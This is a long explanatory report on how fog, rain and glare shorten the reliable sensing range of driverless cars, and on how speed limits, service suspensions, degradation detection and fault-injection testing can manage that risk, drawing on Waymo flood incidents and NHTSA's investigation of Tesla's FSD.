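Radar works better in fog because of its longer wavelength. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) gives the wavelength of car radar as about 4 millimetres, at least 100 times the size of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog almost unaffected. Heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does because raindrops can be several millimetres across.

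Some conditions are worse in combination. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes how low sun reflecting off a wet road can completely hide lane markings from a camera.

### How much range the sensors lose

Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office ran cameras, lidars and radars outdoors for two years, pointing them at fixed targets up to 250 metres away. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) reports results from selected days. In rain of over 100 mm an hour, with some hail, the radar signal from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, to about 1% of its normal strength. Later that day, rain of less than 7 mm an hour sometimes blurred the camera's image more than the heavier rain, because droplets formed on the window of its housing.

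The radar signal also weakened over a foggy morning, even though visibility stayed about the same. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water building up on the sensor and the targets. Water on the sensor's cover can weaken radar waves even if they pass through fog easily.

*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes indoor tests with a pedestrian dummy in dense fog and in rain of up to 98 mm an hour. In the paper's model, fog weakens lidar far more than radar, while rain weakens radar slightly more than lidar. The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites experiments in which rain of 45 mm an hour cut lidar's recognition distance by about 30%.

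*Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) estimates that a car's lidar could register objects only up to 17 to 19 metres away in heavy fog on a test track. This estimate may be too high. Lee calculates the range by dividing 3.912 by the fog density and calls this constant the 5% contrast threshold, but 3.912 corresponds to a threshold of 2%. The constant for 5% is about 3.0, which gives a range of about 14 metres in the same fog. A separate statistical fit to six test runs predicted the distance at which the lidar first detected an object, with an average error of 2 metres.

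Glare can also make sensors detect obstacles that don't exist. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) reports tests of a mobile robot that measures depth optically. Severe glare raised its rate of false obstacles from 0.9% to 43.2%, and its emergency stops from 0.12 to 6.84 per 10 metres travelled. Giving less weight to unreliable measurements cut the stops to 0.85 per 10 metres. Results from a small robot don't reliably predict how often a car would brake for glare, but the same kind of error on a road could cause a rear-end collision.

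### From a signal to a recognised person

A lidar may get a few points back from a pedestrian's coat at 40 metres, but the software may need many more to distinguish the person from a bush or a patch of fog. The car may therefore reliably recognise people only at a much shorter distance than its sensors can detect them, and that shorter distance limits its safe speed.

In fog with a visibility of about 50 metres, a car would drive much too fast if it set its speed as though its sensors could recognise objects 50 metres away. In the simulation by Panwar and colleagues, lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres, and *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study that found no lidar points beyond 20 metres. Ritter (2025), in *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems*, describes tests in which neither lidar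 nor an ordinary camera could detect pedestrians about 30 metres away.

Recognition also depends on training. Panwar and colleagues tested a camera-based detector, trained on clear images, on simulated fog. Its accuracy score fell by 19% in light fog and by 61% in dense fog. A detector trained on foggy images lost only about 7% on the same dense-fog images. Using software to remove the fog from the images before detection helped much less. The tests covered only vehicles, and even the better detector missed about four in ten of them in dense fog. Many of the missed vehicles were far away, and the detector trained on clear images missed almost as many in clear weather.

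*ATN3D* (2026) reports that in heavy fog, two systems that combine lidar and radar were on average 26% and 28% less accurate at long distances than at short ones, with the sharpest drops for small objects.

At night, the headlights can limit how far a car's camera sees. DVN (2025), a trade newsletter, gives the example of a pedestrian 55 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right of the lane. Low beams may light this person too poorly for a camera to recognise them, even in clear air.

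A car's safe speed depends on the distance at which it reliably recognises hazards, which can be much shorter than the average recognition distance. If a car recognises half of all pedestrians by the time they are 50 metres away and 999 in 1,000 by 30 metres, its reliable distance is much closer to 30 metres than to 50.

### The stopping-distance rule

To stop before it reaches a stationary hazard, a car needs enough room to react and then brake:

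*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

- *v* is the car's speed in metres per second.
- *t* is its reaction time in seconds, from the moment the hazard comes within reliable range until the brakes take effect.
- *a* is its braking deceleration in m/s².
- *d* is the reliable detection distance in metres.

The first term is the distance the car covers while reacting, and the second is its braking distance. Solving for the highest safe speed gives *v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*. With *d* = 50 metres, *t* = 0.5 seconds and *a* = 6 m/s², *v* is 21.7 m/s, or about 78 km/h. The car travels about 11 metres while reacting and 39 metres while braking.

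| Braking | Highest speed for *d* = 50 m | Highest speed for *d* = 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (dry road) | 78 km/h | 46 km/h |
| 4 m/s² (wet road) | 65 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 34 km/h | 21 km/h |

The braking values are only examples. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Multiplying these by gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²) gives a maximum deceleration of roughly 7 to 8 m/s² on a dry road and 1 to 6 m/s² on a wet or icy one.

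A computer's short reaction time is an advantage. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) cites the values that American road designers use for human drivers, a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 3.4 m/s². With those cautious values, the speed limit for a car whose sensors can see only 50 metres ahead is about 42 km/h.

Poor visibility can also lengthen a computer's reaction time. *Radar and video*, from the research institute imec, reports that its combined radar and camera system took 411 milliseconds to detect road users in difficult conditions, such as darkness with people partly hidden, compared with 725 milliseconds for cameras alone. If these were the full reaction times, the limit on a dry road with *d* = 50 metres would be about 80 km/h for the combined system and 74 km/h for the cameras. The detection times come from the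 system's developer, and a real car also needs time to plan its response and apply the brakes.

The UN motorway rules for Level 3 cars, reproduced in Ritter, require a detection range of at least 46 metres to drive at up to 60 km/h and 150 metres to drive at 130 km/h. On a wet road, a car braking at 4 m/s² after a half-second reaction would need about 181 metres to stop from 130 km/h. The 150-metre minimum is therefore too short for that speed in the wet, but the rules also require the system to adapt its speed to bad weather.

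### When detection comes too late

If the car is going too fast to stop within its detection distance, it hits the obstacle at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vt*)), provided it has begun to brake before impact. The table shows what happens when a 2,000 kg car on a dry road recognises a stationary obstacle 20 metres away, with the same half-second reaction time.

| Speed before braking | Speed at impact | Energy at impact |
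|---|---|---|
| 46 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| 50 km/h | 22 km/h | 36 kJ |
| 60 km/h | 42 km/h | 138 kJ |
| 78 km/h | 68 km/h | 360 kJ |

A car travelling at 78 km/h can stop in time if it detects an obstacle 50 metres away, but if it detects the obstacle at only 20 metres, it hits it at 68 km/h. At the shorter distance, increasing the car's speed by 20%, from 50 to 60 km/h, nearly quadruples the energy at impact, because the car travels farther before it brakes and has more energy to lose. A small reduction in speed can therefore prevent a great deal of harm, even if the car is still going slightly too fast to stop in time.

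### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the hazard is stationary and that the car can recognise it from distance *d*. If two cars meet head-on in a narrow lane and recognise each other at 50 metres, each has 25 metres to stop. On a wet road, that lowers the maximum safe speed from 65 to 44 km/h.

A person who steps out from behind a parked van may be only a few metres away when the car's sensors first see them clearly. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) calculates safe speeds for a car passing 1 metre from a large parked vehicle on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Under cautious assumptions about who might emerge, the car has to slow briefly to less than 1 m/s, which is below walking pace. Few passengers or following drivers would accept slowing that much beside every parked van, so developers have to decide how likely a hidden pedestrian must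 be before the car slows.

The car also can't measure *d* directly. It could try to estimate *d* from the weather, but Smith and colleagues' rainfall measurements could be off by up to about 20 mm an hour, even with several instruments at one site. Their sensors also took time to recover after heavy rain ended, probably because they were still wet. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly, so a car may enter a fog bank at a speed that was safe a few seconds earlier.

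Lee proposes continuously estimating the sensor's range from the laser light that nearby fog reflects. Ritter objects that by the time fog shows up in the lidar data, it is too late to switch the system off. Lee's method could still help a car slow down as fog thickens gradually, but it would be less useful at the edge of a dense fog bank.

Grip is uncertain for similar reasons. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that stopping distance depends on the tyres, the car's mass and the road surface as well as the brakes. The car can sense how slippery the road is under its wheels, but the road may turn icy 30 metres ahead.

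Slowing down also raises the risk of being hit from behind. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 39 km/h in fog on a wet road, and a human driver approaches from behind at 80 km/h. The driver notices the car from 20 metres away, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s². The two cars collide at a relative speed of about 37 km/h. If the driverless car had stopped in the lane, the driver would have hit it at the full 80 km/h before starting to brake. Driving slowly is therefore safer than stopping in this example, though bright rear lights would help in either case.

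### What combining sensors can restore

Sensors that fail in different ways can compensate for one another. In fog, radar can still measure an object's distance and speed. If the camera can recognise the object only at close range, the radar gives the car time to slow down first. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) concludes that radar can partly compensate for what cameras and lidar miss in fog and smoke.

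Tests on recorded drives in real weather suggest that radar can help cars detect objects in bad weather. *RADE-Net* (2026) reports that a radar-only detector beat systems using lidar, with or without cameras, in almost all types of bad weather, but did worse in normal weather. It also had trouble telling cars from buses and lorries, because their radar reflections are similar. *DinoRADE* (2026) found that combining radar with a camera improved detection in normal weather and kept it robust in bad weather.

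Some radar systems scored higher in bad weather than in good, but this doesn't mean that conditions such as fog help radar. *DinoRADE* attributes the higher scores to differences in the number and distance of objects in the recordings from each type of weather.

Simulations can also make radar look better than it is. *FogDrive* and *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) both added weather effects to the camera and lidar data but not to the radar data. Even with this advantage, adding radar to cameras and lidar in *FogDrive* raised the detection score by only about one point out of 100, and the gain was smallest in dense fog. The simulated radar faced forwards and covered fewer than half of the vehicles within range, so radar on all sides might have helped more.

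A car doesn't always need to identify an object before braking for it, so a strong radar echo can be useful even when no other sensor confirms it. But radar also picks up harmless things such as metal signs and drain covers, so a car that braked hard for every unexplained echo would often stop for no reason.

Combining sensors helps least when the same weather affects all of them. Fog weakens both cameras and lidar because both rely on light. Smith and colleagues recorded a morning of heavy rain in which the camera, lidar and radar all degraded. Slush thrown up by a lorry could cover all three within a second. These are common-cause failures. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier research had given little attention to such combined faults.

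Other kinds of sensor may partly solve this problem. In Ritter's fog tests, a thermal camera and a *gated camera* could both show the pedestrians at 30 metres. A gated camera sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light reflected from a chosen distance is due to return, which blocks most of the light reflected by nearby fog. Ritter worked on a project that developed a gated camera, so the results need confirmation from people with less of a stake in it.

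### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla relies mainly on cameras, and US regulators have investigated how its cars perform in poor visibility. Waymo's robotaxis also carry lidar and radar.

One argument for using only cameras is cost. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts a camera module at $30 to $80 and a lidar unit at $450 to $8,000. Cameras also read signs, traffic lights and lane markings, which are made for human eyes. Even Bradai (2025), arguing on behalf of the supplier Valeo for combining sensors, calls camera perception mandatory.

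There is also some evidence that cameras work better than lidar in heavy rain and fog. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* cites studies in which *stereo vision*, which measures distance by comparing images from two cameras, kept 70% of its valid data in both conditions. Lidar kept 40% in heavy rain and 20% in fog. But the share of valid measurements doesn't show how often either system would recognise a person. The result also doesn't apply to a single camera, which must infer distance from the appearance of a scene. According to the same paper, that method's typical error is 15% to 30%, or 7.5 to 15 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

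*RAF* (2026), the most direct comparison of sensor combinations, supports using several. Adding lidar to a system with cameras and radar raised its detection score in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4, so lidar evidently remained useful even though rain and fog weaken it. But adding a camera to systems with lidar and radar sometimes improved performance in bad weather and sometimes reduced it, because a blurred or blocked image could mislead software that couldn't tell which sensor to trust.

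*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* reports that people crash into pedestrians and cyclists disproportionately often in rain and fog. Matching human vision would therefore be a low standard, though supporters of cameras often point out that people drive using only their eyes. None of these studies compares the crash rates of camera-only and multi-sensor cars in the same weather, which would be the best evidence.

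The evidence favours adding radar, and probably lidar, for fog and darkness. If radar extended a car's reliable detection distance from 20 to 50 metres, the car could drive at 65 km/h on a wet road instead of 39. A camera-only car can still be safe in fog if it slows down enough to follow the stopping-distance rule. The greater danger is that it may overestimate how far it can see, with no other type of sensor to reveal the mistake.

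## When should a driverless car slow down, stop or not set out in poor visibility?

A car that overestimates how far it can see will drive too fast in fog, and better perception software may be years away. Operators can reduce the harm sooner by limiting where, when and how fast their cars drive. Suppose 1% of a fleet's driving hours are in dense fog, and 30% of its injuries happen in those hours. Keeping the cars parked in dense fog would prevent those injuries and lose 1% of the service, even if the operator doesn't know why the software fails in fog or how to fix it. Lower speeds also reduce the harm from late detection, as the previous section showed.

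These limits work only if a person or the car detects when they apply, so a weather limit in the operational design domain (ODD) needs a means of enforcement. An operator that recognises two-thirds of the foggy hours prevents 20% of the injuries, instead of the 30% it would prevent by recognising all of them. The operator can use forecasts before a trip, but once the car is moving, the car depends heavily on its own sensors.

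### Staying off the road

The earliest precaution is not to set out. A car in its depot can't hit anyone or block an ambulance, and the decision to keep it there doesn't rely on sensors that fog may impair.

Waymo has suspended service several times because of storms. On Christmas Day 2025, it paused rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and told customers this was because of an official flash flood warning, according to Futurism's *Christmas Break*. Guessing Headlights' *Another Week, Another Pause* reports that Waymo resumed service the same day.

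Running fewer driverless cars in a storm limits how many can get stuck, but only a full pause prevents it. Waymo did both in November 2026. Before the storm of 18 November, it reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). It suspended service only after 11 am, and San Francisco's mayor said that at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. One passenger's car stood in a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane. Five days later, with more heavy rain and flooding forecast, Waymo stopped the service at 4 am, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

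Snow may require more such pauses. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026, but the Los Angeles Times reports that two months later the company was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions. If Waymo doesn't carry passengers in snow until those tests are complete, Denver riders will lose the service on many winter days.

Forecasts can also come too late. In May 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and stayed there for about an hour. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo said the storm had flooded roads before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood alert. Fog can be even harder to forecast, because it may fill a valley while the nearest weather station is in sunshine.

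### Keeping off certain roads

An operator can also keep its service running but close the most dangerous roads to its cars. Waymo did this after an accident in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, when an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, as Ferrell reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026).

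The car detected the danger but responded wrongly, so better detection alone would not have prevented the accident. Slowing down helps in fog, but deep water can carry away a car even when it is moving slowly.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could also let them drive onto other flooded, fast roads. As an interim remedy, on the day of the accident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, but left that software unchanged. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it could apply the new limits to every car at once. The permanent remedy was still under development three weeks later, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

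The limits did not keep the car in Atlanta from driving into floodwater a month after they took effect. By then Waymo had also paused its freeway rides while it updated its software.

In fog, keeping robotaxis off motorways would probably help most. A robotaxi that can safely drive at only 40 km/h fits in with traffic on many city streets but would be a dangerous obstacle on a motorway.

### How a car can tell that it isn't seeing well

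*Degradation detection* is software that checks whether the sensors can still detect enough for the car to drive. This is difficult mainly because an empty road and thick fog can both produce an empty list of objects. To tell them apart, the software has to check for something that the sensors should detect when visibility is good.

A detailed map can help the car estimate how far it can currently see. Suppose the map shows a traffic sign ahead that the car normally recognises from 120 metres away. If the car recognises it today only from 50 metres, its range has probably shrunk by more than half. A sign is bright and reflective, so the car must assume a shorter range for a pedestrian in a dark coat. Without a detailed map, the software could measure how far ahead it can follow the lane markings or how far ahead the lidar can detect the road surface.

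Any such estimate contains errors, so the car needs a safety margin. It might, for example, set its speed as though its range were 20% shorter than the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%, the true range would be even shorter than that in only about one case in 44. The margin lowers the highest safe speed only slightly, from 65 to 58 km/h for an estimated range of 50 metres on a wet road.

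The software should also determine why the range has shrunk. Mud on the sensors can shorten it as much as fog can, but on a clear day, drivers behind can still see a muddy robotaxi. In fog, they may see no further than the robotaxi can, which makes stopping much more dangerous.

### One drive into a fog bank

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 100 km/h on a wet motorway. It reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s². Its developers have programmed it to leave at the next exit if its highest safe speed falls below 60 km/h, because other traffic will be much faster. If that speed falls below 30 km/h, it must leave the traffic lanes as soon as it can, even if that means stopping on the shoulder.

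The speeds in the table come from the stopping-distance rule, with the 20% margin.

| Estimated range | Range after the margin | Highest safe speed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 160 m | 122 km/h | Continues at 100 km/h |
| 100 m | 80 m | 84 km/h | Slows down gently |
| 50 m | 40 m | 58 km/h | Heads for the next exit |
| 30 m | 24 m | 43 km/h | Continues slowly to the exit |
| 15 m | 12 m | 29 km/h | Moves to the shoulder if the exit is too far away |

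If the range settles at 30 metres with 2 kilometres left to the exit, the car gets there in just under three minutes. It can then wait in a car park until the fog clears.

The plan works well if the fog thickens gradually. But suppose a car travelling at 84 km/h reaches the edge of a dense bank, and the range drops from 100 metres to 30. If the software takes two seconds to register the change, the car covers 47 metres before it starts to slow, then another 101 metres slowing to 43 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s². For almost 150 metres, it is driving too fast for the distance it can see. If a stopped vehicle comes into view 30 metres ahead just after the car enters the bank, the car hits it at about 72 km/h, even if it brakes at 4 m/s².

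A 20% margin can't cover a 70% drop in range. Braking hard at the edge of every fog bank would shorten the dangerous stretch but increase the risk of a rear-end collision. An advance warning would be more useful, for instance from another robotaxi that has just driven into the fog. The car needs about 160 metres to slow gently from 100 to 43 km/h, so a warning 300 metres before the fog would leave enough room.

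### When stopping is the wrong response

Suppose the same car stops in its lane instead of continuing to the exit, and help takes ten minutes to arrive. If 500 vehicles an hour use that lane at 80 km/h, about 83 will reach the stopped car before help does. If the car drives on at 43 km/h, only about 11 will catch up with it before the exit, and any collision will be less severe, as in the previous section's example.

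A vehicle that stops in fog can be hit by another. In the early hours of 29 January 2012, smoke from a brush fire mixed with fog over Interstate 75 near Gainesville, Florida. Drivers suddenly lost sight of the road, and cars and lorries collided on both carriageways, killing eleven people. One survivor told reporters that he had stopped and was talking to the driver of the next car when another vehicle hit that car.

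The pile-up shows that a stopped vehicle can become an obstacle hidden from the next driver, and that each collision then adds more obstacles. It can't show how much safer it would have been to keep moving, because the vehicles all had human drivers and many had stopped because they had already crashed or because wreckage blocked the road.

Stopping in the lane is still the right choice if the car can't follow the road even at walking pace, or if something blocks the way. The car should then keep its rear and hazard lights on and warn any other robotaxis on the same road. If it can see just far enough to creep along, stopping on the shoulder is usually better than stopping in the lane. But the shoulder isn't safe either, because drivers in fog sometimes follow the edge line or drift across it.

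Floods create a similar problem at lower speeds. During the storm of 18 November, one Waymo in San Francisco stopped in the lane with the shallowest water and blocked traffic there, according to Infobae. Campbell describes another that sat in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. The car in San Antonio made the opposite mistake by driving into deep water.

SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo taught its cars to slow down for water because earlier versions had stopped in traffic for small puddles. That change may have led the cars to drive into floods. SFist's only evidence is a video on Reddit, and Waymo hasn't confirmed the explanation. Even if that explanation is wrong, any single depth threshold involves a trade-off between blocking roads that the car could have crossed and driving into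 floods. Measuring the depth more accurately would reduce both mistakes.

### When to start again

The Florida pile-up also shows the danger of resuming too early. The highway patrol had closed the road after an earlier crash and reopened it about three hours later, when officers thought visibility had improved. The fatal collisions began about half an hour after the road reopened. State investigators found that the patrol lacked effective guidelines for reopening roads.

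A driverless car or fleet should therefore require better visibility to start again than to keep going. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds *hysteresis*. A thermostat uses the same idea, turning the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. In the motorway example, the robotaxi leaves the road when its estimated range falls to around 50 metres. If it could return as soon as the estimate rose to 51, patchy fog might send it back and forth between the motorway and the car park. Its developers might instead require 80 metres for at least 20 minutes.

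A stricter threshold for setting out also makes sense because mistakes have different consequences for parked and moving cars. Stopping is risky for a moving car, so it shouldn't stop for a trivial reason. A car in a car park is safe, and waiting another ten minutes only delays the trip. If it leaves too early, it has to merge into traffic in poor visibility and may soon have to stop again. Its sensors may also still be wet. In the British outdoor tests, sensors took time to recover after heavy rain.

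During the November storm, Waymo told customers in its app that rides would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". Requiring a clear forecast as well helps prevent the fleet from returning during a brief lull.

The ten-minute wait for help would also be less dangerous in a car park than in a traffic lane, so a car that has reached a good stopping place can require much better visibility before setting off again. A car stuck in a lane should creep to the shoulder or an exit as soon as it can see well enough to do so, even if visibility is still too poor to resume the trip.

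### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

The largest official investigation of degradation detection concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, so the main purpose of its degradation detector is to warn the driver in time to take over.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often precedes a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

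The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver properly. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. An alert that late is almost useless, given how long drivers took to respond in the takeover studies described earlier.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced its degradation detector as part of that change. It started work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it didn't know when Tesla had released the improved version or which cars had it.

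Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended using cameras alone. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he argued that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar added more noise than useful information. He also made the common argument that people drive using their eyes. NHTSA notes that Tesla later announced a "breakthrough" in processing camera data that it said eliminates the effect of glare. If so, it could help with low sun, but a camera still couldn't see a car completely hidden by thick fog. Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the upgraded investigation, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

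On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). The agency also asked how often FSD's visibility detector is right, raises false alarms or misses poor visibility. NHTSA could use those figures to judge whether Tesla had accepted too many missed warnings in order to avoid false ones.

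In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A gentler alert may make sense if most alerts are false, since drivers learn to ignore constant alarms. But a silent yellow message is easy to miss, and NHTSA wants to see any tests that Tesla ran before making the change.

The letter also lists public statements that could lead drivers to expect too much of FSD. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website states that drivers must actively supervise the system and that it doesn't make the car autonomous. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was performing poorly, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

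Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. By late November, there appeared to be no recall, no formal finding of a defect and no published reply.

NHTSA believes there may have been more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data made it hard to identify every crash in which FSD was on. The agency has asked how many miles were driven with FSD, but to compare FSD with human drivers in fog, it would also need to know how many of those miles were in fog. There is stronger evidence that the system failed to give the driver a useful warning in several crashes, and Tesla's own analysis suggests that its update would not have helped in most of them.

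### What cancelled trips cost

A suspension prevents robotaxi accidents, but it leaves people without a ride. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), or about 3,000 an hour on average. Some passengers can postpone their trips, but a nurse on the way to a night shift may have to walk through the storm or find another car.

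A suspension could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers switch to human-driven cars. Suppose that in a certain storm, robotaxis would injure 2 people per million trips and human drivers would injure 3. If every passenger switched to a human-driven car, the suspension would add one injury per million trips. If half switched and the rest stayed at home, injuries would fall from 2 to 1.5. But that improvement would come entirely from people staying at home, and the same reasoning would justify taking human drivers off the road. Waymo claims lower crash rates than human drivers, but those rates are averages and don't show how its cars compare with human drivers in dense fog.

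Stranded cars also affect people who never chose to ride in them. When Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 23 November, it said it was helping to keep roads clear for first responders. In a flood, a robotaxi could crash less often than a human driver and still do more harm overall if it blocks fire engines more often.

The operator has to decide whether to suspend service before it knows whether the storm will arrive. Suppose a suspension does 1 unit of harm to passengers and the company, and prevents 5 units if the storm is as bad as forecast. Suspending service is worthwhile if the chance of such a storm is above 1 in 5, even though up to 4 in 5 suspensions might be unnecessary. Shorter pauses and restrictions on only the most dangerous streets would reduce the harm from a false alarm.

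Operators may still wait too long to suspend service, because they lose fares when they do, while other people bear much of the harm when a car gets stuck. Regulators could check for this if operators published the rainfall and visibility at which they stop and resume service. Waymo's recall report mentions its new weather limits but gives no figures.

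## How can anyone show that the fallback makes driving safer overall?

A fallback can hurt people and still be worth having, as long as it prevents more harm than it causes:

*net benefit* = harm averted by warranted fallbacks − harm caused by all fallbacks

A fallback is warranted if carrying on normally would have been more dangerous. The second term covers every fallback, including warranted ones, because a van can still hit a car that had a good reason to stop.

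Suppose a fleet falls back *N* times and a share *w* of those fallbacks is warranted. If a warranted fallback averts harm *A* on average, and any fallback causes harm *C* on average, the net benefit is *N*(*wA* − *C*). This is positive only if *A* is greater than *C*/*w*. In the earlier false-alarm example, about 1% of alarms were warranted, so a warranted fallback would have to avert, on average, more than about 100 times the harm that a fallback causes.

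The table shows an invented fleet with 100 warranted fallbacks a year. Without them, 20 of those 100 failures would have injured someone.

| Fallbacks a year | Chance that a fallback injures someone | Injuries prevented | Injuries caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 fewer |
| 10,000 | 1 in 400 | 20 | 25 | 5 more |
| 5,050 | 1 in 400 | 20 | About 13 | About 7 fewer |

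In the last row, halving the number of false alarms makes the fallback worthwhile, even though each stop is no safer than before.

Injuries that the fallback causes are much easier to count than injuries it prevents. A van hitting a stopped robotaxi can be recorded as a crash, but someone has to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the stops. The formula also leaves out failures that the car never detected, so a fallback can have a positive net benefit and still fail to activate in most of the situations where it is needed.

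### Estimating crashes that did not happen

Developers can simulate the same few seconds of driving with and without the fallback, as in the tests of a simple checker described earlier. The checker prevented every crash into an obstacle that the driving model ignored, but it also made needless emergency stops for an obstacle in the next lane. These results don't show how often a real car would ignore an obstacle, or how often the vehicle behind would hit a car that stopped unnecessarily.

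To estimate those frequencies, a simulator needs traffic that behaves roughly like real traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated episodes with the planning software from Autoware, an open-source driving system. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, compared with about once every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. But the simulator gave the planner the exact position of every object, so the test couldn't measure sensor failures or show whether a monitor would have caught them.

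Another way to estimate a crash rate is to run a small set of carefully chosen tests and weight each one. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* uses 118 cases of 15 seconds each, or about half an hour of driving. This is far less driving than billions of miles, but the result depends heavily on the weights. If they understate how often a sensor fails next to a lorry, the estimated crash rate will be too low.

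Parts in a simulated car don't fail on their own, so engineers deliberately disable a part or corrupt its output to see how the rest of the system responds. This is called *fault injection*. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines each injected fault by its type, trigger condition, duration, severity and the hazard it is expected to cause. The faults in that study were bad high-level commands, such as an instruction to skip a checkpoint or drive through a restricted area. The tests examined whether a monitor detected the problem while the car could still recover, and how often it rejected a sound command.

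*FaultGene* (2026) describes a language model that writes such tests for hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which real computing hardware runs the driving software on a simulated road. Preparing one type of fault took 10 minutes with the model, compared with an estimated 12 hours by hand.

The researchers compared the results with those from ADDT, an earlier hardware-in-the-loop test system, in three driving scenarios. The generated tests reproduced the earlier pattern of which scenarios and software modules were most sensitive to faults, but the absolute values differed. The matching pattern is good enough for finding weak points in a design, but using the values in the net-benefit formula would be risky. The 72-fold saving is based on the researchers' own estimate of the manual work.

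Track tests can check whether the simulation is realistic. An engineer can cut the power to the lidar on a real car travelling at 30 mph, with a soft dummy vehicle following behind, and measure how far the car goes before it stops. Each run takes a long time to set up, so engineers can't do enough of them to measure how often a rare crash happens. Investigations of real incidents can find causes that nobody had thought to simulate, as Exponent's report on the Cruise crash did. The report showed in detail how the car injured someone by pulling over, but it covered only one event.

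### Why rare combinations are hard to test

Twenty types of fault can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testing each combination in ten road situations, in five kinds of weather and at ten moments would take 95,000 tests for the pairs and 570,000 for the groups of three.

Testers can't leave out the timing of faults to save work. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes tests on a simulated engine controller that received the accelerator pedal sensor's signal late. The controller coped with this fault during the first 120 seconds of the drive, but between 175 and 375 seconds the same fault caused unacceptable changes in engine speed. In another test, the pedal sensor was stuck at one value while the engine-speed signal arrived late, and the combination caused the system to go from safe to faulty behaviour.

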